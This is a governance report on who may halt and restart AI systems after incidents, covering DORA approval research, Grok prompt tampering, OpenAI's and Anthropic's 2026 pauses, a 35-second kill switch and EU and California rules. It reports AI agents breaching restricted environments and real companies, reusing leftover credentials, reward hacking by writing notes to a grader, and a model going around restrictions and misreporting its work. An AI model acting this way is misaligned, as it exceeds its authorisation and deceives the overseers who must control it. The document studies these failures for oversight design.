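Surveys of software teams suggest that formal approval can slow changes without making them safer. The best known come from DORA, a research programme now part of Google. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, draws on four years of these surveys, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations.

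The surveys asked how often teams released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly teams restored service after a failure and what share of changes failed. They also asked how teams approved changes. Some teams needed an external body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, to approve every change. Others needed approval only for high-risk changes, relied on peer review, or had no approval process.

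Teams that needed external approval released less often and took longer to deliver changes and restore service. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams that used peer review or had no approval process performed better overall. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not clearly related to performance. Forsgren and colleagues concluded that approval by an external body was worse than having no approval process.

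DORA's 2019 report, which surveyed about 1,000 people, found much the same. Teams with heavyweight approval processes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers, and the report found no evidence that formal external review was associated with fewer failures. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be among the best performers. The 2023 edition reported that teams with faster code reviews had 50 percent higher software delivery performance.

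These are correlations in self-reported data, mostly from people who chose to answer a survey. A company with fragile software may release slowly and also set up a board because it has had failures, in which case the board wouldn't have caused the poor performance. Respondents may also misremember how often their changes fail.

How failure is measured also matters for AI. Suppose 5 percent of a company's changes fail, and one change in 10,000 causes a catastrophe. A board that prevented only the catastrophes would reduce the failure rate from 5 percent to 4.99 percent. No survey could detect that difference, although the board might be worth its cost. DORA's findings are therefore good evidence about ordinary software changes but weak evidence about rare disasters.

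They are still a good reason not to send every AI change to a board. At 200 changes a week and ten minutes each, its members would meet for more than 33 hours a week and probably understand few of the changes well. The company could use peer review and automated tests for most changes, which still keeps the author from approving her own work. It could reserve independent approval for restarts after serious incidents, which should be rare enough for reviewers to examine closely. This also fits Sagan's warning about adding more and more reviewers.

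### Grok's instructions, May 2025

In 2025 the AI company xAI found that written reviews of its system prompt weren't enough. On May 14 its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic.

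According to xAI, the change violated its policies, and whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process. In NIST's terms, xAI had at least part of CM-3 but hadn't adequately enforced CM-5. It promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and said it would publish Grok's prompts and set up a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers.

Restricting access is the most useful of these measures because it can stop a change before Grok uses it. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders look for problems, but they have to trust that the published version is in use. A monitoring team can shorten the next incident if its members are allowed to withdraw a prompt or disable the bot themselves. xAI didn't say whether they are. It also didn't name the person who made the change, explain how the circumvention worked or say who decided to reverse the change.

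Something similar had happened in February 2025, when users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made that change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company reversed it once people pointed it out. If his account is right, xAI had three months' warning that one person could change the prompt alone. Like Knight after its test-data loss, it seems to have fixed the particular error but not the wider weakness in its controls.

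Ordinary change management applies fairly well to prompts, because a prompt is a text file and software can prevent its author from deploying a new version alone. Dual authorisation would require a second person to read and approve the change. That might not help if the author has authority over the reviewer, so the reviewer also needs someone else to appeal to.

### Where the comparison breaks down

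Another Grok incident shows that reading a proposed change may not be enough to catch a problem. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code that supplied the bot's instructions. The update had been active for about 16 hours. xAI said that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts. Staff had to remove instructions in turn and test the results to find which lines were responsible. Those lines included instructions to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human, which a reviewer might well have approved.

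Changes to a model's weights are harder still to assess. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. Someone who knew exactly what was in the training data could reasonably have expected worse code, but probably wouldn't have expected harmful answers on other subjects.

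When engineers change a valve or a trading program, they can often trace what the change will affect, though they don't always do so, as the Knight case shows. After changing an AI model, staff have to test the system's behaviour across many tasks, including some that seem unrelated to the change. A company could therefore safely treat few AI changes as standard. Even a like-for-like replacement may not qualify, because two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently.

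Releasing the change gradually helps, but a small trial can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 100,000, it would give about ten a day after a full release to a million daily conversations. The person who approves the trial should therefore also decide what staff will keep measuring after it ends.

Rollback is also less complete for AI. Restoring Grok's previous prompt changed its future answers, but people had already read and copied the earlier ones. Fixing Knight's router couldn't cancel its completed trades either, but exchanges keep records of trades. An agent's emails, new accounts and purchases may be harder to find.

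An old version may also start work in an environment that the newer version has changed. It could use notes or passwords that the newer version saved, much as OpenAI's agents used key material left behind by earlier agents in July 2026.

An AI rollback plan therefore needs to cover the agent's actions as well as its software. Operations staff can restore the earlier version, while security staff revoke passwords and remove accounts that the agent created. Someone also has to contact the people the agent affected and correct any false information it sent them. Each task needs a named owner, and the approver should know which are unfinished before allowing the old version to run.

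## How do AI companies divide these powers today?

The large AI companies have published rules for approving a new model, and several of those rules name a committee or an officer. They have published much less about who can restart a model after it misbehaves. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed the most, partly because both halted some of their work in 2026 and explained why.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

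Two documents describe OpenAI's arrangements. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets new legal requirements. When it released the second document, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

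Under the *Preparedness Framework*, staff compile one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, reviews both and judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose other conditions. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

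OpenAI says leadership may decide without the group's advice, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision by withholding it. That makes sense for a halt, because nobody should have to wait for a committee before stopping a dangerous model. But the rule also covers approvals, so the chief executive could let a model run without hearing from the group. OpenAI could keep this rule for halts and require the group's advice before a release or restart.

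OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and provides the money and staff for carrying out the framework. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme in much the same way. Every member of OpenAI's group knows that the company's leaders could drop them for objecting too often, even if they have never done so.

The framework has one rule about halting. If a model reaches the "critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI doesn't say who orders this halt or who declares the standard adequate.

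The rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out critical capabilities in its model Astra. In its May document, the company said it had treated some models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule that out. Doing the same with Astra would have meant halting all development of the model, but OpenAI paused only part of the work. It may have counted its new security requirements as the missing standard, which would have ended the halt almost as soon as it began. If so, whoever writes the standard also controls how long the halt lasts.

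Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the 2025 version, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides whether to make them, as with other decisions. This means he could change a rule that restrains him, although the board could reverse the change.

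The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Response teams investigate an incident, contain it if necessary, and hold a retrospective "if needed". OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. The Hugging Face intrusion was both a safety failure and a security failure, so staff following only one plan might have missed part of the problem.

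In this document, OpenAI doesn't name anyone who approves a restart, but it lists seven officers or groups who may propose changes to the document's wording, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer. OpenAI could be just as specific about who approves restarting a model, and the decision rights it promised in August would fill that gap.

By November OpenAI had tied safety review more closely to training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, a model needs a safety review before advancing to each new stage. The resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's safety committee oversees them. "May" leaves unclear which decisions the group sees, and a restart might not count as advancing to a new stage.

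### The board's Safety and Security Committee

The committee that oversees these decisions had four members in 2025. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse decisions or order a different course of action.

Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The article described this as the authority to halt a release, which is a stronger power than requesting a delay. The board's power to reverse decisions may explain the difference, since management would be unwise to refuse a request that the board could turn into an order.

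Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI has good reasons to keep the details of an unreleased model secret, but it could publish how many times the committee asked for a delay without revealing much about any model. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the committee has changed any decision.

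The committee has some independence from management. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it in 2024. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a central part of their agreements to let OpenAI restructure. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and he may observe meetings of the company's board. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told the Associated Press he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

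Calvin's point about staff matters most for a restart, because four part-time directors can read a summary of a repair but would need their own engineers to check it. A year later, California, one of the parties to the agreements, sued OpenAI. The November 2026 lawsuit alleges that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim.

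### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team studied whether models could cause catastrophes and how to prevent them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face intrusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and quoted OpenAI's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

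Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. The Next Web also reported that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, had moved to work on AI that improves itself.

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached a critical threshold, and the chief executive decides what to do about it. The Next Web's original article therefore overstated the change when it argued that a named team had previously made this judgment and that nobody outside could now tell who did. The reorganisation affects the people who collect the evidence, and it could still weaken the process if nobody compares what the separate specialists find. The Hugging Face agents combined hacking skill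 with a habit of coordinating, so an expert in either subject alone might have underestimated them.

The new arrangement could also help, because specialists who work beside engineers see problems sooner, and warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. But The Next Web also reported that OpenAI had moved its safety staff back into the research organisation in July. If Jain answers to the executive who wants research runs to finish, the specialists lose some independence, whatever the team is called. Letting those specialists take concerns directly to the board's committee would reduce the problem.

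### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users accurately what work it had done.

Jain said that a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle is more useful but also more likely to go around a restriction, while training it to stop at every obstacle makes it lazy. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so by holding it back, OpenAI withheld an improvement that customers would have noticed.

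This is good evidence that safety concerns can stop a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence of how the company divides these powers, because Jain didn't say who made the decision. Altman may have accepted a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, or the safety staff may have decided themselves. OpenAI also hasn't published the standard that the model failed to meet.

### A faster way to stop

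OpenAI has since built much of the company-wide stopping tool that it promised in August. Its *Control Room*, announced in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks research workloads and cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains how Control Room stops a job. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it an identification number. Each time the job asks a model for output, the computers running the model check whether that number is still authorised. Once Control Room has recorded the job as terminated, they reject its requests. If Control Room fails, they reject every request. There is a 35-second delay because the computers store recent authorisations to cope with the volume of checks. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

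At OpenAI, a researcher or an automated monitor can order a job stopped, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The job's own software may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. This is safer than asking the software to shut itself down, since researchers change that software constantly and an agent might interfere with it. A job could still do damage with instructions the model had already written, such as a script set to run overnight. CIOL noted that OpenAI had published no figures on how often it had used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

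Control Room shortens only the time between a decision and its effect. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that on September 20, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitors raised it, yet the run continued for hours. A reliable cut-off might have ended the run sooner, but it would not have resolved the staff's confusion about whether to stop it.

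The system could also control restarts. Every research job that involves agents must now be linked to an approved safety case, so in principle a job can't begin until somebody has accepted an argument for its safety. OpenAI doesn't say who approves safety cases or whether terminating a job suspends its safety case. If the safety case remains valid, a researcher whose job was stopped might start another one under a new number.

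### What the outside assessors can see

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors" that would work inside the company. ITPro reported that METR would examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo would study whether models could secretly work against their developers, using material that includes records of interventions. Those records could show an outsider how staff handled actual halts. Transluce would look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire would analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

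Critics compared this with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo said that if an employee who wasn't on an approved list contacted its assessors, the assessors would have to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

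That condition seriously weakens the review of a halt. An engineer who thinks a manager restarted a run too early is unlikely to tell an assessor if the company must hear about the conversation first. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors. OpenAI can also redact confidential information before the assessors publish.

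OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. Korbak has his own grievance with OpenAI, but Apollo's account of its terms supports his complaint about access. The assessors, as their role is described, examine and report, and none has a vote on a restart.

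### Anthropic's officer, board and trustees

Anthropic's main safety policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2, which applied from October 2024 until February 2026, made one employee the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, received reports of violations and approved training and deployment decisions under it.

The officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Before deploying the model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust.

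This gave the safety role more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group has, because the officer shared in the decision. But the officer was still an Anthropic employee, and the decision went to the board and Trust without needing their approval. The Trust's main power took longer to have an effect, since it could eventually replace directors who ignored bad decisions.

Version 3 took effect on February 24, 2026, and rebuilt the policy around regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, so the division of roles in version 2 may not hold in every detail today. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* groups those goals under security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The goals describe what the company hopes to achieve but don't specify who may stop a run.

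The new version also dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reason was that a careful company that stops alone may only let a less careful one move ahead. A related clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

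Making a pause depend on the company's lead over its competitors also gives executives more of the decision. Safety researchers can judge whether a safeguard works, but they have no special knowledge of how large the lead is. Executives have that knowledge, or believe they do, and their commercial interest makes them the most reluctant to pause.

### What Anthropic halted in 2026

Anthropic halted a good deal of work in 2026. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests because an outside tester had mistakenly given them internet access. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading AI companies to reveal that it had temporarily paused some advanced training over such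 concerns.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, describes these pauses and several earlier interruptions.

| When | What Anthropic stopped or undid | What had to happen before work resumed | Who decided, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Three days of training on Mythos Preview | Changes to the training tasks, then a restart from an earlier copy | "We" |
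| April | All changes to its reinforcement learning tasks, for about a month | A rebuilt system and a new certification for each repaired task | "We" |
| From April | Most new product features, and some research | Strict exit criteria for each team | The security team directed the effort |
| Summer | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | A set of safety practices for testing partners | "We" |
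| Summer | Internal cyber tests, briefly | A monitor that blocks escapes, and stronger isolation | "We" |
| Summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks, for several weeks | A similar monitor, with manual review for some tasks | "We" |

In February, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" when nobody had mentioned one. They took this as a sign of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by fooling the grader. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy made before the model had learned the habit. This rolled back the behaviour itself, which a company can do only if it notices the problem early and has kept an earlier copy.

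The April freeze is the clearest example of a restart rule at either company. Teams responsible for training-task quality and monitoring rebuilt the system, while the people who wrote the tasks tested and repaired them. Each repaired task needed a new certification before it could be used in another training run. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repair. As in aircraft inspection, the person who wrote a task did not make the final decision on whether it was fit for use.

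Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes weakened the rule by dismissing the automated monitors' warnings as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for too long. It is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also depends on how staff use the term "false positive".

The summer restart was gradual. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some tasks were waiting for a manual review and others for an improved monitor. Anthropic set different conditions for different risks, as OpenAI did in August. It doesn't say who set the conditions or who judged that a task had met them. It attributes a specific decision only to the security team, and that effort began before the incidents. Anthropic also doesn't cite its scaling policy as a reason for any of these pauses, so managers appear to have decided case by case.

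Nobody could have halted the earliest of the July cases in time, because nobody had noticed it. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, pointed out in a letter that the first incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic concedes part of this, saying that it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but for most reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

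In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that copy the conditions of the incidents, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. The model passes if it gives up and fails if it looks for a solution outside the exercise. Passing such a test would be useful evidence for a restart, though models may learn to recognise the test.

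### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers' published policies deal mainly with what a model can do before release. Google DeepMind (2025) said its Frontier Safety Framework includes explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, alongside the critical levels that trigger its strictest measures. Under an earlier version, from February 2025, the company was to submit its plans for dealing with a dangerous model to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, for approval.

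In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta commits to stop developing a model that poses a critical risk the company cannot reduce. Research and product teams review the remaining risk, with help from other specialists when needed, and a leadership team approves the release. In its framework of the same month, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment until it has a way to deal with the risk. Executive officers or their delegates approve deployment, and internal auditors and the board provide oversight. Of the four companies, Microsoft comes closest to the three lines model.

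xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 addresses a system that is already running. xAI said it would temporarily shut the system down if letting it continue would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe, and would keep it off until it had a more targeted response. It also promised a review afterwards. This is close to a restart condition, but whoever designs the targeted response might also be the one who declares it sufficient.

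The next table compares the companies on halts and restarts. The entries for the last four companies reflect what they published in 2025.

| Company | Who may stop a system | Who reviews | Who approves a restart | Who oversees the approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Response teams; for research jobs, also a researcher or an automated monitor | Response teams after incidents; the Safety Advisory Group before releases | Not stated | The board's Safety and Security Committee, for releases |
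| Anthropic | An automated monitor, for single tasks; otherwise not stated | Its own staff, with an outside review by METR planned in August 2026 | Not stated for the 2026 halts | Not stated for restarts; under version 2, the board and the Trust saw release decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Internal councils | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Not stated | Research and product teams, with other specialists | Not stated | Not stated |
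| Microsoft | Not stated | Staff who assess the model before deployment | Not stated | Internal auditors and the board, for deployments |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Rules for releasing and rules for restarting

Companies probably wrote release rules first because a release is easier to plan. A release has a planned date, a finished model and a team that wants it to happen. A restart follows an unexpected event and may involve a half-trained prototype that customers will never see.

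OpenAI could extend its release rule to cover some restarts. The *Preparedness Framework* applies to any significant change in how a model is deployed that makes the existing reports on it "no longer reasonably applicable". A serious incident could meet that standard, because it shows that the safeguards didn't work as reported. The restart would then need a new report, a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by the chief executive. But the framework mostly concerns deployment, and in July OpenAI was testing a research model. The advisory group settles doubtful cases, so it could claim authority over restarts of research models if leadership let it.

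The *Frontier Governance Framework* offers less protection. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI promises to update its published safety report if an incident has undermined the basis for calling the risk acceptable, but it doesn't promise to keep the model switched off until the update is finished.

AI companies have begun to set rules about the evidence needed for a restart. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls these proposals initial guidelines and says it is working on a framework to codify them. Anthropic went further in April by making certification of repaired training tasks a condition that staff had to meet. None of these rules identifies the person or body with authority to approve a restart after a serious incident.

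The companies may have decided privately who approves a restart. OpenAI's incident plan could list an approver for every kind of system, and staff can follow an unpublished rule as well as a published one. Keeping the rule private may also slightly improve security, because an attacker who knew which executive approved restarts might try to impersonate that person. Companies could avoid most of that risk by publishing the approver's job title without the name and requiring a second approver. But as long as the rule stays private, outsiders can't check whether a company followed it, and a board committee that is told only about releases may not know that a restart took place.

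## What do laws and official standards require?

Few laws require companies to disclose who approves a restart, which is partly why companies can keep this private. Most AI laws and standards cover stopping a system, investigating a failure or reporting it to the authorities. Who must comply also varies. EU law bases many duties on what an AI system is for, while US states have concentrated on the developers of the largest models. International standards bind only organisations that adopt them or whose customers require them.

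### Stopping a high-risk system in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed rules for *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants or helping to run a water supply, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a lift. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it.

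Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the provider of software that ranks job applicants to design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". If an employer stopped the software partway through, a safe state would presumably be one in which applicants it had not yet ranked were not rejected as a result.

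Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer therefore authorises people to use the stop button that the provider supplies. The article lets deployers organise their own staff, so the employer can choose a recruiter, a manager or a security engineer.

If the employer has reason to think, even without proof, that using the software as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend the software and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Article 26 doesn't mention the disadvantages of stopping, which the stopping rule described earlier weighs against the harm. The requirement is easy to apply to hiring software, since people can read applications instead for a week, but suspending software that helps control a water supply could itself endanger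 people.

Article 20 gives the provider a separate duty. If the provider has reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate". A provider that can repair the fault quickly may therefore not have to stop the system.

The Act does require a second person in one situation. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where the requirement would be disproportionate. This is a true separation of duties, but it applies to individual identifications, not to restarting the system.

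### Reporting an incident before changing the evidence

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any *serious incident* to the national authorities. The term covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

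Deployers must tell the provider "immediately". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Commission interprets this as within 24 hours in its draft guidance. The Commission published the draft for consultation in September 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. OpenAI's rebuild of its package server in July 2026, which cleared the agents' message board, shows why this rule is useful.

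The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission. It can also send an incomplete report first, so the rule need not delay a repair by more than an hour or two. The provider could copy the weights and logs at once, because copying them would not alter anything.

The limit may not cover emergency containment, because the article refers to an "investigation" that alters the system, and revoking a runaway agent's passwords is arguably not an investigation. Taylor Wessing reads the limit more broadly, as a ban on any alteration that could affect the later evaluation. A company can avoid the problem by sending the authorities a short notice as soon as it halts the system and recording any change it had to make before then.

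### Postponed dates and research models

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and critical infrastructure;
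- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus postponed the sections containing Articles 14, 20 and 26, but not the chapter containing Article 73. The reporting duty in Article 73 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were also postponed. A provider could therefore argue that nobody has to report until December 2027.

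The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A major repair after a halt could count as a significant change and so bring the system under the rules. This is sensible, but it also gives a provider a reason to prefer a small repair.

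The Act's largest gap for AI developers is that it excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covered it. The argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if OpenAI was already selling it. A lawyer might also ask whether a test remains excluded once its agents have broken into a real company.

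### How the Code of Practice divides responsibility

The *EU AI Act* has separate rules for *general-purpose* models, which people can use for many tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93.

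artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code or by another method. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed the code's Safety and Security chapter, but Meta declined to sign the code.

The chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A company can assign them in its own way, but the following arrangement satisfies the code.

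| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and assessing risks | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
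| Assurance | Telling the board whether these processes are adequate | Internal auditors, with outside auditors where appropriate |

This closely resembles the three lines model, with the board above it. Its most useful rule keeps the monitoring executive out of research and product development, so at least one senior person can examine an incident without also being responsible for finishing a training run.

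But the executive who owns the risk also manages the response to an incident, and in this arrangement that may be the head of research. The chief risk officer can check what the head of research does but has no stated right to refuse a restart. A company could probably follow the code while letting the head of research approve a restart over the chief risk officer's objection. It could prevent this by giving the chief risk officer a veto that only the chief executive or the board can override.

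Some companies will have to rearrange their roles. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's briefing, warns that the code's compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' current ideas of who is responsible. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft that a developer could adapt, with sections on defining responsibilities and allocating resources.

The chapter comes closer to governing restarts than the rest of EU law does. A developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards or, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model, and then reassess the risks. It must also record how it decided to proceed. These rules could cover a restart after a serious incident, but the developer sets its own test for acceptable risk and chooses who applies it.

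### Deadlines that don't hold up a restart

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) counts its incident deadlines from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. An initial report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The five-day category fills a gap in Article 73 by including cyberattacks and models copying their own weights out of secure storage. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face, so its first report would have been due by July 25 under this timetable.

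The initial report must describe the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. It doesn't have to include a *root cause analysis*, which explains why the model produced the harmful behaviour and which safeguards failed, but the company must add this analysis once it has it. The company must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a complete final report within 60 days after that.

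An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company makes that judgment itself, so it could declare an incident resolved, restart the model and send the final explanation two months later. An early restart may be justified if the model has strong safeguards, but whoever approves it should know that the cause is still uncertain.

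The chapter also gives examples of signs that a company has a healthy attitude to risk. One is an anonymous survey that finds staff comfortable raising concerns. Another is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. Because these are only examples, the chapter encourages protection from retaliation but doesn't strictly require it. OpenAI or Anthropic could use an anonymous survey to ask whether on-call staff believe they are allowed to stop a run.

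### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. Covering internal use is important because the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that customers couldn't buy. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

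A company that published a clear rule for approving restarts would therefore be legally bound to follow it. This benefits the public, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the rule vague, because a promise of "appropriate review" is harder to break than a requirement for a named officer's signature.

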